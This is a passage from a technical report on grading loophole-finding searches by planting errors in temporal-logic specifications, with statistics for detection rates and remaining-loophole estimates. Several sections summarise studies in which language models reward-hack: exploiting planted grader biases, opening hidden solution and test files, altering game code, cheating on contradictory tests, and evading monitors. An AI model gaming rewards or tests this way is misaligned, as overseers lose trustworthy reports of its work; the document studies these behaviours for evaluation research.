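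Existing software does most of this. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) lists the model checkers PRISM and Storm among the tools that handle LTL on Markov decision processes. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to extract the best policy.

For the mutant without G ¬s, a loophole must satisfy F g ∧ G(d → b) ∧ F s. An automaton for this needs only five states: nothing has happened yet, the parcel has arrived, the parcel is damaged, both have happened, and a dead end for robots that break the door rule. Suppose the robot can reach the recipient over a ramp, each crossing has a 30% chance of damaging an intact parcel, and the battery lasts for three crossings. The best policy for exploiting the loophole is to cross, go back, cross again and deliver, which damages the parcel with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

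The saved policy should include the automaton's state. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) notes that a policy that needs no memory on the product may need memory in the environment. For example, when the door is unlocked, a robot exploiting the dropped G has to remember whether it has already gone through, because it should head for the door first and then for the recipient.

Any probability above zero proves that a loophole exists, but hardly any search will find it within its budget if even the best policy succeeds only once in a million attempts. The experimenter can set a minimum probability, say 5%, as long as they do so before the search runs and state it in the report.

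The witness is worth keeping because labels are often wrong. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) examined benchmarks that label Dafny specifications as strong or weak, where a weak specification permits more than one output for some input. To prove that a specification is weak, its tool stores an alternative program that verifies against the specification, and an input on which that program's answer differs from the original program's. One specification labelled strong, for a method that counts the rungs to add to a ladder, required only that the answer not be negative. A program that always returns zero therefore passed, even though the correct answer for one ladder was 462.

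In the single-method files of one automatically labelled benchmark, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were in fact weak. The tool found another 19 weak specifications labelled strong in a benchmark that people had labelled by hand. A separate validator rechecks every stored proof, regardless of its source. A loophole experiment can do the same with a small program that replays the witness in the simulator and evaluates both formulas on the resulting trace.

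### When the environment is too large

The procedure needs a finite set of states that fits in memory. Volk and colleagues' example, a board game for small children, already has about 22,500 states, and a physics simulator with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many. If the robot's sensors don't capture the full state, no algorithm can decide in general whether the probability of reaching a given set of states exceeds a threshold. The experimenter can still run the computation as if the robot observed everything. If this shows that no loophole is reachable, then none is reachable with limited sensors either.

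Simplified models can help in a similar way. If a model allows everything the real environment allows and more, and it has no loophole, then the environment has none either. If the model does have a loophole, the experimenter has to replay it in the full simulator to see whether it works there too. Writing the witness by hand is often easier. Somebody who has just deleted G ¬s knows to look at the parcel, and can script a robot that drives back and forth over the ramp.

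If scripting fails, the experimenter can run a separate search with information the graded search lacks. Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues (*Property-Based Mutation Testing*, 2023) did this for models of a car's automatic transmission and an aircraft's elevator control. They planted faults in the systems, not the specifications, and counted a fault only if some test made the faulty system violate a requirement that the original met. To find such tests, they gave an optimiser the location of each fault and had it disturb the signal there as much as possible. In 30 runs per fault, each of up to 1,000 iterations, it exposed 47 of 60 faults in the transmission and 83 of 100 in the elevator control. They inspected the remaining 30 and concluded that all were equivalent mutants.

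The test suites being graded came from methods that did not know where the faults were, and they exposed only 42% to 57% of the detectable faults. For a planted specification error, the equivalent of revealing where the fault is is to show the separate search the reference specification φ and reward it directly for satisfying the erroneous specification φ′ while violating φ.

The search being graded must not also supply the witnesses, because any loopholes it missed would be left out of the calculation. In the transmission experiment, randomly generated tests exposed 25 of the 47 faults, a score of 53%. Counting only the faults that those tests exposed would have raised the score to 100%. Pooling what several graded searches find reduces the distortion, but loopholes that all of them miss are still left out.

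Some mutants will remain unresolved, with neither a witness nor a proof that none exists. Bartocci and colleagues propose leaving them out, which was safe in their experiment because inspection confirmed that the omitted mutants were equivalent. In other experiments, the unresolved mutants may include the hardest loopholes, so the experimenter should show how much they could change the detection rate. Suppose 160 mutants have witnesses, 40 are unresolved, and the search succeeds on 80 of the 160. The detection rate is 50%, but it would be 40% if all the unresolved mutants had loopholes that the search missed.

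If the search finds loopholes in ten of the unresolved mutants, the experimenter should report those ten separately and look harder for witnesses to the other 30. Adding the ten to both the numerator and the denominator would give 90 out of 170, or 53%, but that figure would include the search's successes among the unresolved mutants and leave out its possible failures.

### Errors that the same behaviour exposes

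If the door is unlocked, the robot can start in the depot, drive through the doorway without ever getting authorisation, and deliver an intact parcel. This trace exposes both door errors. If the robot always starts outside the doorway, every loophole in the mutant with the reversed implication is also a loophole in the mutant with the dropped G. The converse is false, because a robot that at some point carries an authorised badge down a corridor violates the reversed clause but can still exploit the dropped G.

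In software testing, one mutant subsumes another if every test that kills the first also kills the second (*Cerebro*, 2021). Here the reversed implication subsumes the dropped G. Mutants that subsume each other are duplicates, because exactly the same behaviours expose both.

Such overlap can be extensive. Bartocci and colleagues found that four tests were enough to expose all 47 faults in the transmission, and twelve to expose all 83 in the elevator control. Whether a search finds one behaviour that exposes many mutants can therefore change its score by dozens. *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* (2017) describes a large study by Papadakis and colleagues in which subsumed mutants inflated mutation scores, and accounting for them could change an experiment's conclusions.

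The usual way to detect redundant mutants is to run every test on every mutant and compare the results. As Gopinath and colleagues explain, this doesn't work for fuzzers, since a fuzzer may generate different inputs for each mutant. A loophole search has the same problem, but specifications can be compared directly. To check whether mutant φ′ subsumes mutant φ″, the experimenter can repeat the earlier computation with a longer formula, testing whether any behaviour possible in the environment satisfies φ′ ∧ ¬φ ∧ ¬φ″. If none does, every loophole in φ′ is also a loophole in φ″.

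The experimenter should keep one mutant from each set of duplicates. They should also keep subsumed mutants, because removing them could empty a whole category. In the robot's case, it would remove the missing "always", the most common human error. But the report should give a second detection rate based only on the mutants that no other mutant subsumes. This rate will usually be lower, since these mutants have the narrowest loopholes.

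### Loopholes that an optimiser has reason to use

A witness proves that the mutant permits an unwanted behaviour, but not that an agent trained on the mutant would behave that way. Fellner and colleagues draw a related distinction for systems that involve chance or free choice. In their example, a drinks machine should take in two units of water at each refill. If a fault makes it take in one or two at random, a given test may or may not reveal the fault. If the machine always takes in one, the second drink after a refill is certain to fail.

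For specifications, we check whether exploiting the loophole helps the agent satisfy the mutant. Let v′ be the highest probability with which any policy satisfies φ′, and v the highest probability with which any policy satisfies both φ′ and φ. If v′ is greater than v, every policy that is optimal for the mutant exploits the loophole with probability at least v′ − v, because it satisfies φ′ with probability v′ but satisfies both φ′ and φ with probability at most v. If v′ equals v, at least one optimal policy never uses the loophole.

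Suppose the robot can also take a long corridor, where the parcel is never damaged but the battery runs out one time in ten. If the robot takes the ramp, the parcel always gets there, but each crossing has a 30% risk of damaging it. The secured door is unlocked and leads to a storeroom that is not on the way.

Under the reference, the robot's best route is the corridor, where it succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 70% on the ramp. Without G ¬s, damage no longer matters, so the ramp succeeds every time, and v′ is 100% while v is 90%. An agent that maximises its chance of satisfying the mutant will take the ramp and damage the parcel in at least 30% of its deliveries. Dropping the G from the door clause leaves both values at 90%, because visiting the storeroom without authorisation, though now allowed, doesn't make a successful delivery more likely.

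A loophole that brings no advantage can still matter. If two policies score equally, an optimiser may pick the bad one by chance, and if an unguarded door happened to be a short cut, even a small reward for speed would favour using it. These mutants therefore belong in the experiment, but the experimenter should mark them and calculate their detection rate separately. Training an agent on φ′ does not reward it for finding their loopholes, whereas a search for anything the author might dislike could find them easily.

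## Running the search and deciding what counts as a find

Once the experimenter has a set of mutants and a saved witness for each, they run the search on every mutant under conditions close to real use and check what the search reports.

### The conditions of a run

The search gets only the faulty formula and the environment. The experimenter has to hide the reference specification, the witness, the name of the mutation operator, and the results from other mutants. File names and comments must not reveal the mutation either, as a file called "missing_always_03" would.

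The experimenter should fix the budget in advance and measure it in whatever the search uses, such as simulator steps, hours of computation or a language model's tokens. The result can depend on the size of the budget. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a language model that graded another model's answers during training. Answers with a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words, earned a bonus. The researchers used a separate grade without the bonus to detect when the model in training began to exploit the bias. Exploitation began in six of the eight training runs, at steps 68, 91, 116, 301, 460 and 478. If each run counts as a search, the detection rate is 3 in 8 with a budget of 300 steps and 6 in 8 with a budget of 500. The experimenter should therefore log when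 each find occurs and report the rate at several budgets.

The experimenter should also limit how many behaviours the search may submit, say to ten per mutant. A reinforcement learner may go through millions of episodes, and a few will exploit a loophole by accident. If the experimenter checks every episode against the reference, the search gets credit for loopholes that nobody would have picked out in practice.

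Most searches involve chance, so each mutant needs several runs with different random seeds. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the programs and models that reward language models during training. In one, training against a judge with an exploitable flaw collapsed with 5 of 10 seeds, so a single run could have made the flaw look harmless or disastrous. The detection rate should be an average over seeds, because counting a mutant as found if any seed succeeds amounts to giving the search a larger budget. A search with a 20% chance of success per run has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs.

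The search should also run on the unchanged reference, mixed in with the mutants so that a language model cannot assume that every formula is faulty. No behaviour can both satisfy and violate the same formula, so a find on the reference means that the checking software is broken. The experimenter can also check the behaviours from this control run against every mutant to measure how many loopholes turn up by accident, and compare the result with the detection rate. For example, a robot trained on the correct specification may still occasionally crush a parcel, and such a delivery satisfies the mutant without G ¬s.

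*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) used a similar control to test verifiers, here programs that check a language model's answers and decide its reward. Ray paired deliberately buggy verifiers with stricter ones and ran a search that picked answers from a fixed pool, with only the reward as feedback. With the buggy verifiers, the search found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 trials on arithmetic and 98 of 100 on tool calls, which are a model's requests to other software. With the strict verifiers, it never found one. However, the task was easy, because the buggy verifier accepted 87% of the faulty tool calls in Ray's main set. If the search's pool was similar, two random picks would include an exploit 98% of the time. A random search with the same budget is therefore another useful comparison.

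A count of zero can also mislead. One existing validator that Ray tested accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it failed to parse any of them. To rule out such a failure, the experimenter can include a mutant so easy that any working search will solve it.

### Falsification guided by robustness

Engineers who test cars and aircraft often use optimisation to look for violations of a temporal formula, a method called falsification. It relies on robustness, which measures how far a behaviour is from violating the formula. For "speed < 2", the robustness at any moment is 2 minus the speed. "And" and "always" take the lowest value among their parts or moments, "or" and "eventually" take the highest, and "not" flips the sign. The behaviour satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative.

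*Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual loop. A generator produces inputs, a simulator runs the system on them, a program computes the robustness, and an optimiser chooses new inputs that should lower it. The loop ends when the robustness turns negative or the budget runs out.

On a mutant this goal is wrong, because a behaviour that violates φ′ is not a loophole. The search has to find unwanted behaviour that still satisfies φ′. One option is to aim for a robustness just above zero. Suppose the author meant G(speed < 2) but wrote G(speed < 7.2). A robot that reaches 7.1 metres per second satisfies the written formula with a robustness of 0.1, but its speed is more than three times the intended limit.

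That works for loosened thresholds, but not for deleted requirements, which no longer affect robustness. Without G ¬s, the delivery robot's robustness is the same whether the parcel arrives intact or crushed. The search needs its own list of outcomes that authors tend to dislike, such as damage and collisions. It can write a formula forbidding each one, then look for behavior that violates that formula but still satisfies φ′.

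The search can also look for varied behaviours. Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adaptive Testing for Specification Coverage* that falsification usually stops at the first violation and, if it finds none, provides little information about whether the system is correct. They translate the specification into an automaton and steer tests towards states and transitions that earlier tests missed. Applied to a mutant, the same method would produce many kinds of behaviour that satisfy it, including one in which no request ever occurs. It still would not target a deleted requirement, because the automaton would have no state for it.

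Eddeland and colleagues note that two logically equivalent formulas can have different robustness values, and they found that the best way to compute robustness depends on both the system and the specification. The experimenter should therefore write all the mutants in the same style and use one definition of robustness throughout. Otherwise, a difference in notation could be mistaken for a difference between two kinds of error.

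### Reinforcement learning and language-model agents

A reinforcement learner gets a reward whenever it satisfies φ′. To train one, the experimenter can reuse the product of environment and automaton, this time with an automaton for φ′ alone. After training, the search runs the learned policy and submits some of the episodes. It will probably find loopholes that make φ′ easier to satisfy, such as the damaging ramp, but miss the unguarded storeroom, which brings no advantage.

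A learner that settles on a strategy too early can miss even a loophole that would earn it more reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes language models trained in small grid-based worlds, each with a visible reward and a hidden one for safe behaviour. The models settled on the first strategy that earned reward and never reached the safe policy. Larger models, prompts to explore and longer histories did not fix this. The early strategy in those experiments was unsafe, but a learner that starts with a harmless strategy could just as easily miss a loophole.

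A language-model agent gets the formula, the simulator's code and the tools to run it. The agent looks for a gap, writes a script to exploit it, runs the script and checks the outcome against φ′. Unlike the other searches, the agent can draw on general knowledge. If the simulator has a variable for damage and the formula does not, the agent may guess that the author forgot about damage. In Agrawal's study, described earlier, showing models the results of their previous attempts made them less likely to submit a loophole, so the experimenter should treat the prompt and the feedback as part of the search and keep both fixed.

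### What counts as a find

A find is a behaviour that is possible in the environment, satisfies φ′ and violates φ, so the program that rechecks the witnesses can also check the finds. Studies of language-model training use tests of the same form. For example, *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) pairs a true reward, such as passing all the test cases, with a flawed one, such as passing only some of them. It labels a model as reward hacking when the flawed reward is high and the true one is low.

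The experimenter needs to set rules for some cases in advance. An LTL formula describes an infinite trace, but a simulator run is finite. A finite run can show a violation of G ¬s, because the robot violates it the moment it crushes the parcel. But no finite run can prove that the robot will never deliver, so either the search has to submit a cycle that repeats forever or the experimenter has to put a time limit into both formulas. If the search submits a policy that involves chance, the experimenter needs a threshold, for example that the loophole occurs in at least 5 of 100 test episodes.

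Behaviour may also exploit a bug in the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in a reward from gaps in the environment, but describes the boundary as fuzzy because the two define the task together. The definition of a find settles most cases. If a glitch sets "delivered" to true while the parcel is still in the depot, the robot satisfies both formulas, so the behaviour is not a find, though it is worth reporting. If a glitch lets the robot through a locked door and only the mutant permits that, the behaviour is a find, and the experimenter must also correct the list of unreachable mutants.

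### Finding a loophole and recognising it

Automatic checking is convenient, but it does part of the job that the search would have to do in real use, where there is no φ to check against. There, a search returns behaviours that satisfy the written specification, and somebody has to notice that one of them is wrong. The detection rate therefore measures whether the search finds a wrong behaviour, but not whether anyone would recognise it. If the search submits ten behaviours and the ninth crushes the parcel, the experiment records a success even if an engineer would have stopped reading after the fourth.

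A second score can cover the missing step. Reviewers get a recording or plain description of each behaviour, the requirement in English and the faulty formula, but not the reference. The set also includes harmless behaviours from the same searches and from the control run. Reviewers flag any behaviour they think the author would not have wanted. Among mutants with a witness, the recognised detection rate is the share for which the search found a loophole and the reviewers flagged it.

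The earlier search succeeded on 30 of 40 mutants, a detection rate of 75%. If the reviewers flag 18 of those 30 loopholes, the recognised detection rate is 45%. The report should also include false alarms, since a reviewer who flags everything recognises every loophole. If each loophole comes with nine harmless behaviours and reviewers wrongly flag 10% of those, they raise on average 0.9 false alarms per loophole and only 0.6 correct flags.

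Reviewers may also flag behaviours from the control run. These behaviours satisfy the reference formula, so either the reviewers are mistaken or they have found a real loophole in a formula that was assumed to be correct.

Language models can do some of the reviewing, but they miss a lot. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests of coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so any program that passed was a cheat. Language models that monitored the attempts caught 86–89% of the cheats on short programming problems but only 42–65% on larger software projects. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 detected 45% of cheats when it judged each attempt alone and 63% when it could compare several. Models had more trouble with cheats that depended on the meaning of the task than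 with ones visible in the syntax.

It therefore seems worth showing reviewers several behaviours for the same specification side by side so that they can compare them. Wang and colleagues built an agent that read training logs, which included each answer and its score but not the clean grade, and looked for the point at which exploitation began. According to Gupta and Joshi, it flagged all six runs in which the model exploited the bias. Comparison may also explain this more encouraging result, because the agent could see how answers changed over hundreds of steps, which a reviewer of ten isolated behaviours cannot.

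### Games and coding tasks with planted hacks

Two 2026 studies of hack-verifiable environments provide some of the most direct evidence on planted flaws. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) put a software layer around ordinary text games. The layer checks every action against a rule for each planted hack, so no human or language model has to judge whether the action triggered one.

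The layer gives the agent a simulated file system containing one or more of four hacks:

- a file with the solution to the puzzle;
- source code with a planted bug;
- a file that reveals the opponent's instructions;
- a file whose contents the opponent will read as part of its own input.

Each game has its own bugs. In Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks, the program lets the player put a larger disk on a smaller one. In the word game Wordle, the program adds letters from the secret word to a guess that is too short.

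Twelve models played 21 games. Each trajectory consisted of three games in a row, and on average the models used a hack in 17.2% of trajectories. Individual models averaged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models exploited planted bugs in 34.8% of cases but tampered with the opponent's input in only 3.8%. They hacked more as the games got harder, and less as the solution file became harder to find. In one experiment with ten games in a row, they often needed several games to discover the hack, so a search limited to one game would have missed some hacks. Once they had used the hack, they almost always used it again.

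Roth, Bercovich and Efroni then applied the method to realistic work. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), they added a folder with the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 programming tasks and logged every access to those files. Five agents did the tasks under five different prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks with no warning, in 15.9% when the prompt mentioned that there might be a vulnerability to avoid, and in none when the prompt forbade looking at solutions or tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% with no warning to 59.8% with the vague warning, and was still 16.3% when the prompt named the forbidden folder.

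The agents were asked to win a game or finish a task, so these rates are not detection rates. A low rate can mean that a model did not notice the hack or that it noticed and declined to use it. To grade a search with these environments, the experimenter would have to ask for exploits. A sentence or two in the prompt had a large effect on the rates, which is also a reason to publish the exact wording.

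The logs record only the planted hacks. As Roth, Bercovich and Efroni acknowledge, an agent that cheats in some other way counts as honest, so their rates are lower bounds. The logs can also overcount, because an agent may open a file while exploring and gain nothing from it. A reference formula catches any behaviour that violates it, including behaviour the experimenter didn't anticipate.

The choice of flaw strongly affects how often models cheat. When the same researchers ran four of the models on two other benchmarks, the models cheated on 78–100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench and at most 2% in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 hacked the most of the four on the 89 programming tasks and the least on ImpossibleBench.

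### Planted errors in a training reward

Reinforcement learning is a harsher test because the model has to come across the flaw by itself. Gupta and Joshi report two results from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026). Rewarding the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, and the model did not exploit a flaw that fired only half the time.

Egashira and colleagues trained small language models to do sums with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They planted one flaw in an otherwise correct reward program, so that it also rewarded any answer containing the word "python". Qwen3-1.7B-Base got 20.6% of new sums right before training. One copy trained with the correct reward got 85.6%, and another trained with the flawed reward got 0.6%. A larger model, OLMo3-7B, ended at 93.5% with the correct reward and 2.0% with the flawed one.

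The models learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by a made-up output, rather than just adding "python" to a normal answer. When the planted word was "Certainly", Qwen put it in front of mostly sound working and reached 64.3%. The main experiments showed the same pattern with each of three seeds.

To test a less reliable flaw, the researchers made the reward for "python" fire at random. When it fired 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the model ignored the flaw and learned almost as well as with a correct reward. This result covers only "python", so it is narrower than the survey's wording suggests. For "Certainly", the study reports only that training went better as the flaw fired less often.

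Gupta and Joshi attribute the result when the flaw fires half the time to a low "conditional advantage", but the original study does not give this reason, and the reason does not fit the term's definition. Conditional advantage measures how much better or worse than average the answers containing the trigger are under the correct reward. At the start of training, it is the same however often the flaw fires. A more likely reason is that the flaw gave too little reward. At 50%, writing "python" is rewarded about half the time, whereas a model that learns arithmetic can be rewarded about 90% of the time. That cannot be the whole explanation, since at first the model got only about a fifth of the sums right.

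Whether the model finds a planted flaw also depends on how often it produces the trigger by chance. The researchers planted several three-word phrases, two of which were about equally harmful by their measure. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's answers, and rewarding it reduced final accuracy to about 2%. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9%, and the trained model ignored it and reached 89% accuracy. A different model, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training and so never found that flaw.

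A reinforcement learner can therefore miss a planted error that has a valid witness, either because it never tries the behaviour or because the behaviour does not reliably earn reward. The detection rate should include these misses, but it then describes one learner with one starting point, and a learner with different behavioural tendencies may find different loopholes.

### Searchers that recognise a plant

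Language models are good at spotting written signs that somebody has planted an error, and real bugs seldom come with such signs. Roth, Samanta and colleagues print the reasoning of a model playing Tower of Hanoi, which included the observation that the program carried out an illegal move and "just adds a comment about the bug". The same model found the answer to Wordle in a file called "game_solution.txt".

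A formula can also contain subtler clues. If nine requirements have the form G(a → F b) and the tenth is a → F b, a model trained on text about mutation testing may infer that someone deleted a G. If the reference specification is public, the model may also have memorized the original. In either case it is searching for the edit, so its score will overstate how well it finds mistakes that nobody planted.

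Recognition can also lower the score. In one of the Terminal Bench runs, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it would avoid "exploiting environment quirks or leaked labels". When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a faulty test for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks dropped from 54% to 9%. A model that behaves this way may detect a loophole but not submit it. The prompt should therefore state that the task is to find loopholes, and the experimenter should count refusals separately from failures.

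Several checks can show whether recognition is a problem:

- Give another copy of the model a mixture of planted errors and real human ones, such as wrong formulas from the surveys of LTL learners, and ask which are planted. If it does better than chance, the plants have a recognisable style.
- Rewrite each mutant as an equivalent formula, replace the variable names with synonyms ("undamaged" for "intact") and run the search again. A large drop in the detection rate suggests that the model was relying on appearances.
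- Read the model's reasoning for remarks about tests, benchmarks or deliberate bugs, and report the detection rate with and without those runs.

The last check catches only models that write down what they notice. It is even weaker if the searcher was trained on faulty objectives, because *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* found that such training can make a model's reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour.

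If developers tune a search on the same mutants they use to grade it, the search will get better at finding errors made by those mutation operators, and perhaps at nothing else. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, avoided this problem in a related setting. They wrote trap instructions designed to elicit shortcuts. For example, a model asked for a blog title in double angle brackets can simply return the word "title" in brackets. They kept the trap results out of the training reward, so the model could not learn to evade the traps. When the researchers added a check on whether answers met the user's intent, the share of traps that elicited a shortcut fell from 14.53% to 7.60%. A loophole experiment needs the same separation, with one set of mutants for developing the search and another, built from different reference specifications, for grading it.

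## Turning the count into an estimate

A count of finds describes one search on one set of planted errors. The experimenter needs statistics to estimate how good the search is in general, or how many unplanted loopholes remain. The calculations below all use the same invented campaign, in which an experimenter plants 60 errors in specifications for warehouse robots. Every error has a witness. The search gets one ten-hour run on each mutant and finds a loophole in 45 of them.

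| Kind of error | Planted | Found | Detection rate | 95% interval | Assumed share of real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing "always" | 20 | 10 | 50% | 30–70% | 50% |
| Missing conjunct | 10 | 8 | 80% | 49–94% | 30% |
| Wrong operator | 30 | 27 | 90% | 74–97% | 20% |
| All | 60 | 45 | 75% | 63–84% | 100% |

### The margin of error

With another 60 errors of the same kinds, the search might have found 41 or 48, so the detection rate needs an interval. The textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small samples and extreme rates. If a search finds 10 errors out of 10, the formula gives 100% with no margin of error at all. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of mutants and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

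(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 45 out of 60, this gives 73.5% ± 10.7 points, or about 63% to 84%. For 10 out of 10, it gives 72% to 100%.

One search can be better than another even when their intervals overlap. Suppose a rival search finds 36 of the same 60 errors, a rate of 60% with an interval of 47% to 71%. This overlaps the original search's interval, but both searches were run on the same mutants, so the experimenter can compare them one mutant at a time. If 35 of the rival's 36 errors are also among the original search's 45, the original found ten errors that the rival missed, and the rival found one that the original missed. If the searches were equally good, a split that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

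### Mutants from the same specification

The Wilson formula assumes that the search finds or misses each mutant independently. Mutants of the same specification often violate this assumption, because a search that performs poorly on a long formula or a slow simulator may miss every error planted in that specification.

Suppose the 60 mutants come from 12 specifications, five from each. A standard correction divides the number of mutants by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number per specification and ρ measures how similar results are within a specification. ρ is 0 if those results are no more alike than results from different specifications, and 1 if they are always identical. With ρ = 0.3 the divisor is 2.2, so the 60 mutants give about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the interval widens to 56–87%.

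Another method is to draw 12 specifications at random from the original 12, allowing repeats, and recalculate the detection rate from all their mutants. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. If all the mutants come from a single specification, neither method can show how the search would do on a different one.

Briand, El-Emam and colleagues faced a similar problem in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001). They simulated hundreds of inspections by combining real inspectors' results in different ways, but many combinations shared inspectors. For their statistical tests, they therefore calculated one figure per document, which left them with a sample of eight.

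Running the search on each of the 60 mutants with five random seeds produces 300 results, but still tests only 60 planted errors. Treating the results as independent would wrongly shrink the margin of error to about five points, which is another reason to average over seeds.

### The effect of the budget

Suppose the logs of the invented campaign record 24 finds after one hour per mutant, 36 after three hours and 45 after ten. The detection rate is then 40%, 60% or 75%, depending on which time limit the experimenter chooses.

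Discoveries usually slow down as a search continues. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues note in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* that a fuzzer covers new code at an ever lower rate as it uses more resources. Even when the curve of discoveries is flat, many loopholes may remain that the search can't find.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) estimates how close a fuzzer is to that limit with a method from ecology. If a forest survey finds many species only once, it has probably missed many more. Böhme applied this reasoning to paths through a program. If f₁ paths have occurred exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, the estimated number of unseen paths is about f₁²/(2f₂).

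After 12 hours on an image-processing library, a fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, including 447 it had seen only once and 70 it had seen twice. Those counts suggest that about 1,427 paths were still unseen, which would mean the fuzzer had found 77.6% of the total. The estimated share rose to 97.9% after a day and 99.7% after a week. The 12-hour figure was too pessimistic because it implied a total of about 6,370 paths, while the estimated total after a week was 5,408.

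Even an accurate estimate of this kind covers only what the fuzzer could find with unlimited time. Planted errors can reveal loopholes that the fuzzer would never find. If the search in the invented campaign levels off at 45 finds, the experimenter knows that 15 more loopholes exist, because each has a witness.

### Reweighting by kind of error

Half of the planted errors in the campaign are wrong operators, which the search finds easily. If real authors mostly leave out "always", the overall rate of 75% is too flattering. The experimenter can correct for this by multiplying the rate for each kind by that kind's share of real errors and adding the results:

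0.5 × 50% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.2 × 90% = 67%.

The shares here are invented. In practice they might come from the surveys of human errors described earlier, or from an organisation's past corrections to its own specifications.

The margin of error grows from about 11 points to 13, giving an interval of roughly 54% to 80%, because half of the weight now rests on just 20 mutants. Planting 40 errors with a missing "always" instead of 20 would bring the margin back to 11 points. The interval does not include uncertainty about the shares themselves, but given the detection rates for each kind, any mix of these three kinds would produce a weighted rate between 50% and 90%. A fourth kind of error that nobody planted could have any detection rate.

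### Estimating how many genuine loopholes remain

The reference specifications may themselves permit behaviour that nobody wanted. Planted errors can help to estimate how many of these genuine loopholes there are.

The method is Mills's seeding estimate. Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, traces it to a technical report of 1972 and gives the formula

N = S × n / s,

where S is the number of planted faults, s the number of those that the testers found, n the number of real faults they found, and N the estimated total of real faults. Suppose the search in the invented campaign also runs on the 12 reference specifications and finds six genuine loopholes. The estimated total is 60 × 6 / 45 = 8, which leaves two unfound.

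For the formula to work, the experimenter has to count planted and genuine loopholes in the same way:

- **Recognition.** A genuine loophole counts only if a person notices it, so the planted count should include only loopholes that reviewers also recognised. If they recognised 36 of the 45, the estimate is 60 × 6 / 36 = 10.
- **Budget.** If the search spent only one hour on each reference specification, the right comparison is with the 24 planted errors it found in the first hour. The estimate is then 60 × 6 / 24 = 15.
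- **Duplicates.** Two behaviours are the same loophole if one correction to the formula rules out both.
- **Several loopholes in one specification.** If the search stops at the first find, the author has to correct the formula and run the search again. This gives the remaining loopholes extra chances to turn up, so the estimate may be slightly too high.

The experimenter can also apply the formula to each kind of error separately. Suppose four of the six genuine loopholes come from a missing "always", one from a missing conjunct and one from a wrong operator. Dividing each count by the detection rate for that kind gives 4/0.5 + 1/0.8 + 1/0.9, or about 10 in total. This requires no assumption about the mix of real errors, but if the search finds no genuine loopholes of some kind, that kind adds nothing to the total, even if the search is bad at finding it.

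*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* works through a similar case, a program with 1,200 easy errors, 600 medium ones and 200 hard ones. A tester who has found 480 easy errors, 100 medium ones and no hard ones can estimate the totals for the easy and medium groups, but not for the hard group. To estimate the number of hard errors, the tester has to know in advance what share of the errors is hard.

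Chance matters a lot with numbers this small. If there were 10 genuine loopholes and the search had a 75% chance of finding each, it would find six or fewer about 22% of the time. Even with 12, this would happen about 5% of the time. So although the estimate is two unfound loopholes, there could plausibly be none or as many as six. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, show how to calculate correct confidence limits for Mills's method, for samples of a fixed size and for sequential testing, in which the results so far determine when to stop.

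Mills's method assumes that planted and genuine loopholes are equally easy to find, and confidence limits do not account for the possibility that this is false. The next table shows what happens when genuine loopholes are harder to find. In every row, the search finds 45 of the 60 planted errors and six genuine loopholes, so the estimate is always that two genuine loopholes remain.

| Share of genuine loopholes that the search finds | True total | Actually unfound |
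|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8 | 2 |
| 60% | 10 | 4 |
| 50% | 12 | 6 |
| 30% | 20 | 14 |
| 10% | 60 | 54 |

Planting more errors, even 6,000, would give the experimenter an almost exact detection rate for planted errors but leave the estimate just as wrong. According to Briand and colleagues, John Musa and co-authors objected in the 1980s that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. A later section covers the evidence.

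### Using two searches instead of planted errors

Capture–recapture uses a second search instead of planted errors. It works like the fish census at the start of this report, with the loopholes from the first search as the tagged fish. If the two searches find n₁ and n₂ loopholes, with m in common, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose one search of a larger collection of real specifications finds 30 genuine loopholes and another finds 24, with 18 in common. The second search found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all loopholes, the 24 it found are 60% of the total, so the total is 40. Together the searches found 36, so four would remain.

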